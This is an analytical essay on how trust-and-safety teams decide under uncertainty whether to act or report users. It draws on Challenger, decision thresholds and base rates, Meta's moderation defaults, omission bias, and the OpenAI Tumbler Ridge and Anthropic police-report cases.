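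When the call resumed, Thiokol said that its evidence was inconclusive and recommended launching. A NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed or had anything to add, and nobody spoke up. Boisjoly later explained that he had already made his case and accepted that managers could overrule him, so he saw no point in going on. At five the next morning, a senior NASA official heard that Thiokol had raised a concern about the weather and that it had been resolved. He testified that he would have objected if he had known how many engineers opposed the launch. He might have learned this from a written dissent. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven people aboard.

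#### Who had to prove what

Lund said he changed his mind because Thiokol, which normally had to show NASA that its rockets were ready, found itself trying that evening to show that they weren't. "We couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work," he told the Commission. Boisjoly described the same reversal.

Because the evidence was uncertain, Thiokol would have had to delay if it needed to prove that the launch was safe, but could go ahead if it needed to prove that the launch was unsafe. An engineer could give opposite recommendations without changing their view of the O-rings, depending on which of these they were asked to prove. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, pointed out that Boisjoly could never have proved that the seals would all fail, since five of them held even on Challenger's last flight.

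Ruth and Karim could talk past each other for an hour in the same way. Nobody can show from a draft chapter that the man is planning an attack or that he isn't, so Karim loses if he has to prove the first and Ruth loses if she has to prove the second. Someone should write down the question before the meeting, and anyone who wants to change it halfway through should have to say so.

#### Pressure or habit

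The best-known explanation for the reversal is pressure from NASA. The agency had a crowded launch schedule, and Boisjoly felt that Thiokol's managers were under a lot of pressure to agree. Lund said he had never had such a reaction from NASA and began to wonder what he had missed. The witnesses disagreed about how direct the pressure was. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative at the launch site, testified that NASA had directed the company to reassess its data because the recommendation wasn't acceptable. Mulloy denied this. Mason said NASA's remarks hadn't made much difference to him. In the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Procedures Flawed, Panel Says*, NASA officials said they had rejected the first recommendation because the data "didn't hold together."

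The sociologist Diane Vaughan first thought managers had broken the rules to launch Challenger on schedule, but years in the archives changed her mind (Vaughan, 2004, *Theorizing disaster*). Some of the supposed violations were NASA's normal procedure. For example, the Commission was angry that Mulloy had repeatedly "waived" a launch restriction, but at NASA a waiver was a signed document recording that a problem had received extra review.

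Vaughan found that engineers repeatedly noticed damage to the O-rings, analysed it before the next launch and decided that the risk was acceptable. When the shuttle came back safely, the decision became a precedent for accepting similar or slightly worse damage. Vaughan calls this the normalization of deviance. The engineers who opposed the Challenger launch had written many of the earlier assessments themselves. They were therefore asking NASA to reject a standard they had helped to set, and they admitted that their evidence was incomplete.

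These accounts are partly compatible. Vaughan's account better explains why experienced people saw damaged seals as normal and why a new temperature limit seemed unreasonable to NASA. Pressure better explains why Thiokol changed its recommendation within half an hour, although Mason testified that the private discussion also brought out test results that hadn't come across clearly earlier. Under either account, managers may have sincerely believed the launch was safe. People have studied this meeting so closely because the shuttle was lost. A similar argument before a successful flight would have left far less evidence, so one disaster can't show how often an overruled minority is right.

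### How ethics boards build their own precedents

Precedents also shape the work of the ethics boards that review research on people in the United States. Universities and hospitals usually run these boards, and federal rules require them to check, among other things, that the risks to participants are reasonable in relation to the expected benefits. The rules can't specify how much distress is reasonable in an interview about a bereavement, so board members have to decide, and they often disagree.

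The sociologist Laura Stark sat in on board meetings for *Behind Closed Doors* (2012) and found that members often settled such cases by comparing them with their own board's earlier decisions, which she calls local precedents. A board that has required researchers to offer counselling after one upsetting interview can require the same for the next without reopening the whole argument. This saves time and gives researchers at that university fairly consistent treatment.

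Another university's board may have started with a different case. Over the years, the two boards build up different precedents under the same federal rules, and they can then reach opposite decisions on an identical study, each consistent with its own past decisions. Green, Lowery and colleagues (2006) met this problem when they sought approval for one study at 43 Department of Veterans Affairs clinics. The local boards' responses ranged from exempting the study from review to rejecting it as too risky.

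The same thing could happen in a company with escalation teams in Dublin and Singapore. Suppose the Dublin team's first violent story set in a real place came from a published author, who complained loudly after being banned. The Singapore team's first came from a man who was later arrested with a rifle. A year later, the Dublin team would probably read the novelist's file sympathetically, and the Singapore team would probably read it with suspicion. New reviewers in each office would learn their team's interpretation as the meaning of the policy.

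Following local precedent is a reasonable way to decide hard cases, because arguing each one from the beginning takes longer and gives the loudest person another chance to prevail. But a precedent that exists only in one team's memory is hard for anyone else to correct. Courts publish their reasons, and higher courts can overrule them. A company could similarly circulate short summaries of its hardest decisions among its teams, including the facts that would have changed the result.

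### What carries over to trust and safety

Most moderation can't involve a meeting. A 12-person panel that spends 15 minutes on a case uses three hours of working time, in which one person working at the pace of the Phoenix moderators could judge about 360 posts. Research on discussion therefore applies mainly to the small share of cases that reach specialists, and to the meetings where policy staff decide what a rule means.

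Those meetings also have less time. NIH reviewers read applications and write their critiques before they meet, and nobody gets hurt if they adjourn. NASA could have waited for a warmer day to launch Challenger. In the novelist's case, both waiting and sending the police are risky, because the reviewers don't know whether he is planning an attack. OpenAI's internal debate over whether to report an account to the police also had no option as plainly safe as postponing a launch. The Challenger case is therefore a weak argument for always siding with whoever is most worried.

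NASA and a trust and safety team differ even more in the feedback they get. NASA found out within minutes whether a launch had succeeded and could examine the recovered boosters for damage, yet it still drew the wrong conclusion from its successes. A trust and safety team seldom learns the outcome of a case. After 20 cases like the novelist's, the team might feel experienced but may have learned only how its own members tend to decide.

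The problem of unshared facts probably carries over best, because it needs only people with different information and a meeting that is too short. It is also easy to remedy. Before the meeting, each reviewer can write down a provisional decision and any fact the others may not have seen, and the chair can read those facts out before the discussion starts. Karim's knowledge of the dismissal would then come up first, whatever the majority thought. The written decisions would also show how many people changed their minds.

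Pier and colleagues proposed giving every NIH panel some of the same applications as a benchmark. A company could do the same with old cases to find out whether its teams agree internally but not with each other. Its Dublin and Singapore offices could each discuss the same ten cases every few months without seeing the other's answers. If each office is unanimous but they disagree on four of the ten, more discussion inside either office won't help, and someone with authority over both needs to decide what the rule means.

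## What happens when nobody is sure enough to act

Votes, escalation and meetings can all fail to produce the certainty or agreement needed to act. The case then gets the default outcome, which in moderation is usually to leave things alone. The account stays open, the post stays up and nobody tells the police. Some companies choose this default because they would rather miss some violations than punish innocent people. At others, it happens without anyone choosing it, because cases sit in a queue or wait for a signature.

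### Setting an action threshold

The action threshold is the degree of certainty a company requires before it acts. Decision theory offers a simple way to set one. Let p be the probability that a user is dangerous, W the cost of a wrongful action and M the cost of a missed harm. Acting is a mistake only if the user is harmless, so its expected cost is (1 − p)W. Doing nothing is a mistake only if the user is dangerous, so its expected cost is pM. The company should act when pM is greater than (1 − p)W, which rearranges to:

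p > W / (W + M)

Only the ratio between the two costs matters.

| Cost of a missed harm | Act when the probability is above |
|---|---|
| 50 times a wrongful action | 2% |
| 10 times a wrongful action | 9% |
| The same as a wrongful action | 50% |
| One tenth of a wrongful action | 91% |
| One nineteenth of a wrongful action | 95% |

By the same formula, a company that insists on 95 percent certainty is treating a wrongful action as 19 times as bad as a missed harm, even if nobody there has compared the two. The jurist William Blackstone wrote in the 1760s that it was better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer, a ratio that gives a threshold of 91 percent. He was writing about criminal punishment, and a tip to the police should need less certainty than a conviction because it only starts an inquiry.

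Suppose Ruth puts the chance that the novelist is planning an attack at 3 percent and Karim puts it at 20 percent. Both should want to act if the threshold for acting is 2 percent, and neither should if it is 50 percent. Their disagreement affects the outcome only if the threshold lies between their estimates, so they may be spending an hour arguing over a difference that wouldn't change the decision.

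Each possible action needs its own threshold, because W is far smaller for a closer look at the account than for a police visit. The formula also assumes that acting prevents the harm. If a police visit would stop only one planned attack in ten, M must be divided by ten, which raises a threshold of 2 percent to about 17 percent.

A company that refuses to choose a figure for M/W still has to decide how much doubt is too much, so it still weighs a shooting against a wrongful police visit, but it can't explain how. Any figure will be rough, and many people would fairly object to measuring both harms in the same units.

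### Why most reports may be wrong

The probability in the formula must account for how rare dangerous users are. Suppose software flags 10,000 accounts for possible violence, and 5 belong to dangerous people. Reviewers correctly identify 80 percent of the dangerous users and mistakenly identify 2 percent of the rest as dangerous.

| | Reported | Not reported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 4 | 1 | 5 |
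| Harmless | 200 | 9,795 | 9,995 |
| Total | 204 | 9,796 | 10,000 |

These reviewers reach the right answer on about 98 percent of accounts, but only 4 of the 204 people they report, or about 2 percent, are dangerous. If a missed harm is 50 times as bad as a wrongful report, reporting does about as much harm as it prevents, because 200 wrongful reports are as bad as 4 missed harms.

In this example, only 2 percent of the users Karim picks out are dangerous, even though he catches 80 percent of all dangerous users. He could easily confuse the two figures and overestimate the chance that someone he picks out is dangerous by a factor of 40.

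A second, independent review with the same accuracy would cut the number of harmless users reported from 200 to 4 and keep about 3 of the 4 dangerous ones, so nearly half the remaining reports would be right. The benefit would be smaller in practice because reviewers tend to make the same mistakes.

The result also depends heavily on how many of the flagged users are dangerous, which nobody knows. If 50 of the 10,000 were dangerous instead of 5, about 17 percent of the reports would be right. Companies seldom find out what their users went on to do, so they have little evidence for estimating the number.

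### Two defaults that leaked

In March 2022 the New York Times reported on a training document that told Facebook's moderators to "err on the side of an adult" when they couldn't tell the age of someone in a sexual image. *Internet.gov*, a 2021 law review article, had already described the practice, which moderators called "bumping up." If moderators classed the person as an adult, Facebook could still remove the image for nudity but wouldn't report it as child abuse.

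Meta's head of safety, Antigone Davis, confirmed the rule. In a news report republished by MyJoyOnline, she attributed it to privacy concerns for people who post sexual images of adults. She said that wrongly flagging an image as child abuse could be "life-changing" for the user, and that Meta flagged far more images as child abuse than any other technology company. In *Meta’s Current Policy Ignores Potential Child Abuse and Must be Changed* (2022), the campaign group NCOSE argued that the company should err on the side of children instead.

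Davis was right that a wrongful report can do serious harm. Later in 2022 the New York Times described a father in San Francisco who had photographed his toddler's infection for a doctor. Google's software flagged the pictures, and Google wouldn't restore his account even after the police investigated and cleared him. But that harm alone doesn't justify a high threshold for reporting, because a missed report may allow a child's abuse to continue. Davis's argument supports taking more care over doubtful images. To justify a blanket rule that "uncertain" means "adult", even when a moderator thinks the person is probably 15, Davis would have to show that a wrongful report is worse than a missed child.

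According to internal Meta documents, the company banned an advertiser only when its software estimated at least a 95 percent chance of fraud. If the estimate was lower but the software still rated the advertiser a likely scammer, Meta charged that advertiser more for ads. Jeff Horwitz drew on these documents in a November 2025 investigation, which the Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reprints.

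At face value, Meta was treating the loss of one honest advertiser as 19 times as bad as keeping a fraudulent one. A small business that finds its customers through Facebook might not survive a wrongful ban, but it can appeal, and people who send money to a scammer often never get it back. Meta's implied ratio could also differ from 19, because a 95 percent score from software isn't always right 95 percent of the time. If only 80 in 100 advertisers with that score were fraudsters, the ratio would be 4.

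Higher prices are a sensible milder measure for doubtful cases because they discourage likely scammers without banning anyone. They also meant Meta earned more from each scam ad it sold. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said Meta raised prices to make suspicious advertisers less competitive, and that tests showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower advertising revenue.

Meta also limited how much revenue the team that vetted suspicious advertisers could cost it, however certain the team was of fraud. In early 2025 the limit was 0.15 percent of the company's revenue, about $135 million over six months. It counted revenue lost from blocking scam ads as well as from blocking honest ads by mistake. How strictly Meta treated advertisers also depended on how much they spent. It blocked a small advertiser only after at least eight flags for financial fraud, while some large ones could collect more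 than 500 strikes without being blocked.

Stone said that the 0.15 percent came from a revenue projection and wasn't a hard limit. He also said the documents gave "a selective view," and that user reports of scam ads had fallen 58 percent in 18 months. Reports could have fallen even if the threshold was too high, because Meta could have removed many obvious scams and left the doubtful ones. The documents don't prove that revenue set the 95 percent figure, but they show why it matters whose costs go into the formula. Meta loses money whenever it bans an advertiser, rightly or wrongly, but the losses from failing to ban a scammer fall on its users.

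### Wikipedia's rule for a discussion without agreement

Under its published rules, Wikipedia normally keeps an article when editors reach no consensus on whether to delete it. Volunteers discuss a proposed deletion for about a week, and then an editor who wasn't involved weighs their arguments. If the article stays, anyone can edit it or propose deleting it again later.

The default changes when a mistake would affect someone outside the discussion. If a Wikipedia article is about a relatively unknown living person who has asked for its deletion, the closing editor may delete it unless there is a rough consensus to keep it. When editors can't agree on a contentious claim about a living person, they often remove it. Disputed external links also stay out until editors agree to include them.

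These exceptions broadly fit the formula. An article about a disused railway station does little harm if it is kept despite doubts, but one about a private person's old arrest might be harmful. The rule still favours the status quo, because people who want to keep an article can succeed by prolonging a disagreement they can't win, but at least both sides know this in advance.

A trust and safety team could publish similar rules for disputed cases without explaining how it detects violations. For example, a disputed post might stay up, a disputed ban might expire after 30 days unless someone renews it, and a disputed threat against a named person might go to a specialist the same day.

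### How companies drift into inaction

Facebook's age rule and Meta's 95 percent rule were deliberate, written decisions that a spokesperson could defend. Companies can also end up not acting because of how work is routinely organized, without anyone having decided to give users the benefit of the doubt.

If a police referral needs sign-off from a specialist, a lawyer and an executive, the company has in effect adopted a unanimity rule, whatever its written threshold. There may be a good reason to include each approver, but if one is on holiday, the effect is the same as a vote against the referral, and nobody records the absence as a vote.

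Backlogs also lead to inaction. Meta's safety staff estimated in 2023 that Facebook and Instagram users were filing about 100,000 valid reports a week about fraudsters who had messaged them, and that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96 percent of them. Its goal was to dismiss no more than 75 percent. Doubts about the evidence don't explain that goal, since Meta's own staff considered the reports valid.

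A hacker locked a Royal Canadian Air Force recruiter out of her account, which then began promoting cryptocurrency. She estimated that Meta received more than 100 reports about it. Any reviewer who opened the file could probably have settled the case in minutes, but the account stayed online for about a month or longer after she was locked out. By then, a former army officer had lost C$40,000, and at least four other military colleagues had also lost money.

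A lawsuit described by Hoodline (2026) makes a similar allegation against OpenAI. The plaintiff says human reviewers restored a user's account after the company had deactivated it in August 2025. In November she sent OpenAI a formal notice of abuse, copying the police and the FBI. According to the complaint, the company acknowledged the notice but didn't follow up or warn people named in the user's conversations. OpenAI said it was reviewing the filing and had suspended the relevant accounts. If she is right, somebody could be asked to justify restoring the account, but OpenAI may never have decided what to do about the notice.

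#### The cases that nobody owned

Sophie Zhang's memo is the best-known account of this kind of drift. Zhang, a data scientist at Facebook, worked on fake engagement, such as likes and comments from inauthentic accounts. Facebook fired Zhang in September 2020, and Zhang posted the memo, about 6,600 words long, for colleagues on the last day there. BuzzFeed News obtained it.

Zhang had found that governments and political parties were using fake accounts and pages to mislead their own citizens. In Honduras, thousands of them were promoting the president. Facebook took nine months to act. In Azerbaijan, the ruling party was using thousands more to harass the opposition, and Facebook began to investigate a year after Zhang reported it.

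Handling political manipulation wasn't Zhang's main job, but she wrote that there was so much of it worldwide that she had to decide which cases to investigate and escalate, with no oversight and partly in her spare time. The response to suspicious activity in Bolivia's 2019 election therefore depended on how much time one junior employee had. She found activity supporting an opposition candidate, chose not to prioritize it, and blamed herself when the country later fell into unrest.

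Facebook replied that it had specialised teams for this work, that they had removed more than 100 networks of coordinated fake accounts, and that it investigated each issue carefully, including those Zhang raised. Zhang saw only part of the company, and the teams that ranked her cases lower may have been dealing with more serious problems. But Facebook eventually removed networks in Honduras and Azerbaijan, so doubt about the facts doesn't seem to explain most of the delay. Nobody responsible for acting had a deadline to decide.

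#### Who gets the blame

Even a company with a sensible threshold may find that its staff use a different one. Suppose it has decided that a missed harm is 50 times as bad as a wrongful action, so its threshold for acting is 2 percent. Karim, one of its reviewers, expects trouble whenever he wrongly reports someone. If he wrongly lets someone go, he expects trouble only one time in a hundred, because most missed harms never come to light. For Karim personally, a missed harm is then half as bad as a wrongful action, and he should wait until he is 67 percent sure.

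Complaints may increase this imbalance. Anthropic received about 52,000 appeals against bans in the second half of 2025 and overturned 1,700 bans. Missed harms rarely lead to appeals. But a missed harm that becomes public can bring lawsuits and months of news coverage, and a team may then move towards reporting everybody.

A company can find out how much of its inaction is deliberate by requiring reviewers to give a reason whenever they close a case. A novelist's account might stay open because reviewers think the material is fiction or because nobody replied before the deadline, but only the first reason is a judgment about the novelist. If half of a month's cases close because nobody replied in time, the company needs more staff or fewer sign-offs, and changing the threshold for acting won't help.

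### Whether people prefer to do nothing

A more personal reason for holding back is omission bias, the tendency to judge harm caused by acting as worse than equal or even greater harm allowed by doing nothing. In *Reluctance to Vaccinate* (1990), Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron asked people to imagine a flu that would kill 10 in every 10,000 unvaccinated children, and a vaccine that could also kill. A parent who cared only about the child's survival would accept any vaccine that killed fewer than 10 in 10,000, but many participants were reluctant even when the vaccine was much less deadly than the flu.

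Mark Spranca, Elisa Minsk and Baron studied moral judgments in *Omission and Commission in Judgment and Choice* (1991). In one of their stories, a tennis player has dinner with an opponent the night before a match and knows that an ingredient in the house salad dressing will make the opponent ill. In one version he recommends the dressing. In another, the opponent orders it without prompting and he keeps quiet. He wants the opponent to get ill in both versions, but participants often judged recommending the dressing to be worse than keeping quiet. Those who did tended to think that keeping quiet hadn't caused the illness.

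The tennis result has held up. Jamison, Yay and Feldman (2020) repeated the experiment with 313 people, each of whom read only one version. Participants again judged the harmful action more harshly, by nearly half a standard deviation. The vaccine result is more disputed. Terry Connolly and Jochen Reb (2003) argued that flaws in the earlier questions had produced it, and found no general bias against vaccination when they used their own questions. Ritov and Baron replied with further experiments that found the bias in some people.

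Yeung, Yay and Feldman (2022) combined 21 samples in a meta-analysis and again found an average effect a little under half a standard deviation. But the plausible range was 0.14 to 0.77, and some of their tests suggested that journals had published too few negative results. The effect was stronger when people judged someone's morality or assigned blame than when they chose what to do themselves.

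The evidence that people blame others more for harmful actions than for harmful inaction is better than the evidence that they avoid acting themselves. That difference matters for a trust and safety team because Karim can hold back without having the bias himself, if he expects it from his managers or from the reporter who writes about the novelist.

These experiments mostly asked members of the public or students about strangers in invented stories. A reviewer's job is to prevent harm, and people may be less forgiving when someone with that job does nothing. In most of the stories, the outcome is also certain or has a stated probability, while Ruth and Karim would have to guess.

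Not every preference for inaction is a bias. A company that sends police to an innocent man's home has caused the harm itself, whereas if a user attacks a warehouse, the user has caused the harm and the company has at most failed to prevent it. Many moral and legal traditions treat that difference as important. A company that agrees can increase W when it sets its threshold, but it shouldn't let each reviewer add a further allowance privately, because then nobody knows what the real threshold is.

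### Defaults that favour action

In some areas, doubtful cases tend to produce a report or a removal, which would be hard to explain if people and companies simply leaned towards inaction. The largest of these areas is child abuse material. Federal law requires an American platform that becomes aware of such material to report it to the CyberTipline, a national reporting system that the Stanford Internet Observatory examined in a 2024 report. A platform that knowingly fails to report can face a fine of hundreds of thousands of dollars, while the law largely protects one that reports by mistake. For the company, M is high and W is close to zero, so it has reason to report even when the probability that the material is abusive is very low.

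Companies report a great deal. Even Anthropic, whose main product is a chatbot rather than an image-sharing service, counted 15,079 child safety reports in the first half of 2026. But each report makes work for the people who receive it. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which runs the CyberTipline, has to sort the reports and pass them on, and the Stanford researchers found that police struggled to tell which ones would lead to a child in danger.

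*Putting the Count Back Into Accountability* (2024) makes a stronger criticism, concluding that the current statistics are "large and unhelpful overcounts" because they treat all the material alike. They include images that teenagers send each other, which may be illegal even when no adult has harmed anyone. The paper also says that the number of reports is close to overwhelming NCMEC. If so, a low threshold can also cause harms to be missed, because urgent reports have to wait behind thousands that aren't urgent.

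A company that tends to remove anything close to the subject of sexual violence against minors can also take down posts that condemn it. The Oversight Board overturned Meta's removal of a Swedish user's post that described sexual violence against two minors. The user was reporting on the crimes and condemning them.

The law leaves companies some room for restraint even with child abuse material, because they must report it only once they are aware of it and don't have to look for it. Under Facebook's age rule, a moderator who classed a doubtful picture as adult had not found child abuse material, so the duty to report didn't arise.

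European rules on terrorist content give platforms less room to delay. Since June 2022, a platform that receives a removal order from a national authority has had to take the content down across the European Union within one hour. The authority has already made the decision, so the platform must comply even if its own reviewers still disagree. It can ask for clarification if the order contains an obvious error, and it can challenge the order in court. A platform that persistently fails to comply can be fined up to 4 percent of its worldwide turnover.

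Another European law, the Digital Services Act, comes closer to the novelist's case. It requires companies that host users' content to inform the authorities promptly if they learn of anything that raises a suspicion that a crime threatening someone's life or safety has happened or is likely to happen. Suspicion is a much lower bar than what Mother Jones (2026) calls the "credible and imminent" risk that OpenAI has required. It is debatable whether a chatbot counts as a hosting service.

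#### Threats against Anthropic

No law required Anthropic to make the reports that the San Francisco Standard found in police records. *Anthropic Reported Users to SFPD for Threats Made in Claude Chats, Records Show* (Focal News, 2026), a summary of the Standard's reporting published on December 8, is the fullest account of them. By then Anthropic had reported threats against its executives and staff to the San Francisco police at least nine times that year. Five of the threats came from conversations with its chatbot, Claude, or its customer support service. In each of those cases, the company gave the police identifying details, such as the user's name, email address or billing address.

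| Month | What the user wrote | What Anthropic's employee told the police |
|---|---|---|
| June | A man in Oklahoma, angry about a refund, would come to the office with his pistol | Credible, since a background check had found a history of violence, though Anthropic has no office in Oklahoma |
| July | The user would bomb the San Francisco headquarters that afternoon | Not credible, since no attack had occurred, and the offices were closed that week |
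| August | The user had bought a rifle and had the chief executive "in his sights" | He wasn't worried for his own safety, but the company took threats seriously and wanted a record |

The July report is the clearest example of a company acting on a threat its own staff doubted. Anthropic filed it the day after the supposed attack, so it could hardly have been meant to stop that bomb. The August employee's remark is weaker evidence, because he could have felt safe and still thought the chief executive was in danger. The man who wrote the message told the Standard he had been joking and was embarrassed. The man in Oklahoma said Anthropic "did what it was supposed to do", and he still uses Claude.

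There is a reasonable argument for reporting unlikely threats. Boguslaw, in a critical article for the American Prospect, quotes Anthropic as saying that it tracks concerning behaviour over time to "catch escalation patterns early." A single angry message may mean little, but a third from the same person means more if somebody recorded the first two. A low threshold for reporting suits that purpose, provided that a report only creates a record.

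However, the company can't guarantee that. Anthropic also reported a user's threat against its headquarters to the FBI, which led to a police visit in South Korea. Officers found no dangerous materials, according to Radar Digital's *Threat made to Claude mobilizes FBI and South Korean police* (2026). Once a company makes a report, the police decide what W will be. Partly for this reason, *Anthropic’s new privacy policy*, a LessWrong essay, objects to the company's "good faith" standard for disclosing data, arguing that a false positive sent to the police is "not a minor inconvenience."

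The information a company gives the police also affects whether they can correct a mistake. In the South Korean case, Anthropic shared the user's messages with the FBI. In the August case, Boguslaw writes, Anthropic named the user but refused to show the San Francisco police his messages, citing its own policy. Withholding the messages protects some of the user's privacy but makes it harder for an officer to see that he was joking.

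The San Francisco records can't show how often Anthropic reports doubtful threats, because the ones it dismissed never reached the police. In most of the recorded cases, a missed harm would also have fallen on the company's own employees, including the person who runs it, which gives everyone involved a reason to treat M as very large. Meta's scam victims, by contrast, were strangers to the people who set the 95 percent rule. Anthropic doesn't report only threats against itself. Constantin (2026), in *‘You are never truly anonymous’*, describes a Florida woman whom deputies arrested after the company reported a chat in which she allegedly threatened to shoot up a sheriff's office. Still, Karim would probably have found it much easier to get someone to call the police if the novelist had set his story at the chatbot company's headquarters instead of an industrial estate.

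## The ChatGPT account that OpenAI did not report to police

In June 2025, some OpenAI staff disagreed about a real user in much the same way as Ruth and Karim. The company banned the user's account and didn't tell the police. About eight months later the user, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. Journalists, Canadian ministers and dozens of plaintiffs have since asked how OpenAI reached its decision. The answers come from anonymous employees, lawyers suing the company and the company itself, and they conflict on some important points.

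### From the flag to the shooting

Over several days that June, Van Rootselaar described scenarios involving gun violence to ChatGPT, and an automated system flagged the account. The flag was for "gun violence activity and planning," according to a lawsuit on behalf of an injured 12-year-old (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). A reviewer can't tell from that label whether the software found activity or planning.

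The case then went to human reviewers. They had to decide whether the account broke the usage policies and whether it warranted a referral to law enforcement, according to a letter to Canadian ministers from OpenAI's vice president of global policy (O'Leary, 2026).

The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026), the main source for what happened next, cites people familiar with the matter who said that about a dozen staff debated the case. Some saw the messages as a sign of possible real-world violence and urged the company's leaders to alert Canadian police, but the leaders decided against it. OpenAI, which banned the account, confirmed that it had considered a referral and said that the user's activity hadn't met its criteria.

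These accounts don't describe any argument about the ban. Likewise, Ruth and Karim agreed that the novelist's question broke a rule but disagreed about whether to call the police.

Van Rootselaar then opened a second account, which OpenAI's system for spotting returning banned users missed. On February 10, 2026, she killed her mother and half-brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and then herself. At least 25 other people were hurt. OpenAI found the second account only after the shooter's name became public. *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) confirmed OpenAI contacted them after the attack.

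### What "credible and imminent" required

In June 2025, OpenAI reported a user to the police only if it found a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others. In ordinary English, a risk is credible if there is good reason to think the person may cause the harm, and imminent if the harm may happen soon. A reviewer who felt sure that a user would attack a school the following year could therefore still have concluded that the risk was not imminent enough to report.

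O'Leary described the finding a little differently, writing that OpenAI "did not identify credible and imminent planning." Planning is narrower than risk, because a person can be dangerous without writing down a plan. OpenAI has since stopped requiring a stated target, means and timing, which suggests that reviewers were looking for those details in 2025. Facebook's leaked 2012 manual used almost the same list.

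There are good reasons for a strict standard. OpenAI told the Journal that it weighs the risk of violence against users' privacy and the distress that an unnecessary police visit can cause a person and their family. Some people tell only a chatbot about thoughts that frighten them, and they might stop if they expected to be reported. Because very few of the people who write about violence are dangerous, even careful reviewers would send the police to many harmless users.

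Requiring imminence is harder to defend. It makes sense for a school counsellor, who will see the pupil again next week and can call the police if things get worse. But once OpenAI had closed the account, it had no reason to expect further warning, so it needed to decide in June whether to tell the police. It got another chance only because the user evaded the ban by opening a second account, which OpenAI didn't notice.

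OpenAI's reviewers had the messages, but they presumably didn't know that police had visited Van Rootselaar's home several times over mental health concerns and had temporarily removed guns from it. OpenAI and the police each had only part of the information, like the students in Stasser and Titus's experiment, who each had only some of the facts about a candidate. A reviewer who considers only whether the messages are alarming enough on their own will undervalue a report that the police could combine with their own records.

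Still, the police visits hadn't prevented the attack, and nobody can know whether one more report would have. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, said after the shooting that "this could have been prevented." It might have been, depending on what the police would have done with the messages in June 2025 and what Van Rootselaar would have done afterwards.

### Other cases and younger users

OpenAI staff disagreed with the company about more than one account. Wells reports in the Wall Street Journal article *OpenAI employees have raised alarms internally over failures to alert law enforcement* that staff objected when the company failed to tell the police about users who had described plans for real-world violence to ChatGPT. Since they objected to several decisions of the same kind, they probably disagreed with the company's threshold for reporting users.

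The decision is harder when the user is young. Teenagers write violent things to shock people or to see how a chatbot responds, and officers who arrive expecting a gunman can make a family's situation much worse. But people who attack schools are also often young.

The judge hearing the American lawsuits wrote that Van Rootselaar had "identified herself as a minor struggling with mental health issues," according to CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). Someone who opposed a referral to police could have cited this as a reason for restraint, and someone who favored one could have cited it as a reason to get help quickly.

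OpenAI had fewer options for a teenager then than it has now. It didn't introduce parental controls until that autumn. Since July 2026, it has alerted parents with linked accounts when it deactivates their teenager's account over violence (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks*). Parents may know whether there is a gun in the house, which a reviewer usually can't find out. But the alert reaches only parents who linked their accounts beforehand, and they may not know what to do with it.

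*Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, by Edelson PC, the law firm leading the American lawsuits, asks whether OpenAI's policies took account of the risk of not reporting or only the risk of reporting too much. OpenAI says it weighed both, which leaves open how much weight it gave each.

### Who made the decision

The Journal reported that unnamed "leaders" at OpenAI decided not to call the police. Lawyers for the victims have made more specific claims.

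Lethbridge Herald (2026) describes a British Columbia lawsuit whose plaintiffs allege that "approximately 12 employees" saw an imminent risk of serious harm and recommended calling the police, and that leadership "rebuffed" them. The Journal's sources had said only that about a dozen people took part in the debate and that some of them wanted a referral to police. If all of them had recommended a referral, leadership would have overruled nearly everyone who examined the case, which is much worse than settling a disagreement among staff. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town where OpenAI failed to alert police*, departs from the Journal's account in the opposite direction, saying that the dozen staff themselves decided against a referral.

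In September 2026, people who had been at the school filed 30 more lawsuits against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. They allege that the company's Intelligence and Investigations team found "a credible threat of gun violence against real people" and recommended telling the RCMP. According to the plaintiffs, Chris Lehane's global affairs team, which handles public relations and government policy, then overruled the investigators.

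One plaintiff, a teacher, alleges "on information and belief" that Lehane or someone in his chain of command made the decision and that Altman ratified it. Lawyers use that phrase for claims that a client believes but does not know first-hand.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told NPR it was "absolutely false" that Lehane had been involved in the original decision or that the investigators reported to Lehane. Kwon said the investigators and the legal department report to him, and that political and public relations factors play no part in these decisions.

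| Claim | Status | Who says so |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI flagged, reviewed and banned the account in June 2025, and considered telling the police | Confirmed | OpenAI |
| About a dozen staff debated the case, some urged a referral, and leaders decided against it | Reported | Unnamed people who spoke to The Wall Street Journal |
| About 12 employees recommended calling the police, and leadership rebuffed them | Alleged | Plaintiffs in British Columbia |
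| Investigators found a credible threat and recommended telling the RCMP | Alleged | Plaintiffs in the United States |
| The global affairs team overruled the investigators, and Altman ratified the decision | Alleged | Plaintiffs in the United States |
| Lehane took part, the investigators report to him, or public relations affected the outcome | Denied | Kwon |
| The investigators and the legal department report to Kwon | Stated by the company | Kwon |

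Kwon's denial is about Lehane alone, but the teacher's allegation also covers anyone in Lehane's chain of command. In the passages that Bond quotes, Kwon doesn't say who made the decision, whether the investigators had recommended a referral, or whether Altman approved the outcome.

Kwon is in a much better position than the plaintiffs to know who reports to whom, but he is also the executive responsible for the teams involved, so he has a strong interest in how their work looks. If the reporting lines were the same in June 2025, the investigators and the lawyers had the same boss. He would have been the obvious person to settle any disagreement between the two teams about this account, though he doesn't say in his statement whether there was one.

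OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the lawsuits (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). If the cases continue, internal messages and sworn testimony may show who was right, which affects what OpenAI needs to fix. If public relations staff overruled a finding that the threat was credible, the company should take that power away from them. If the investigators' own managers applied the criteria honestly and the account didn't meet them, the criteria were the problem, and changing who decides wouldn't have helped.

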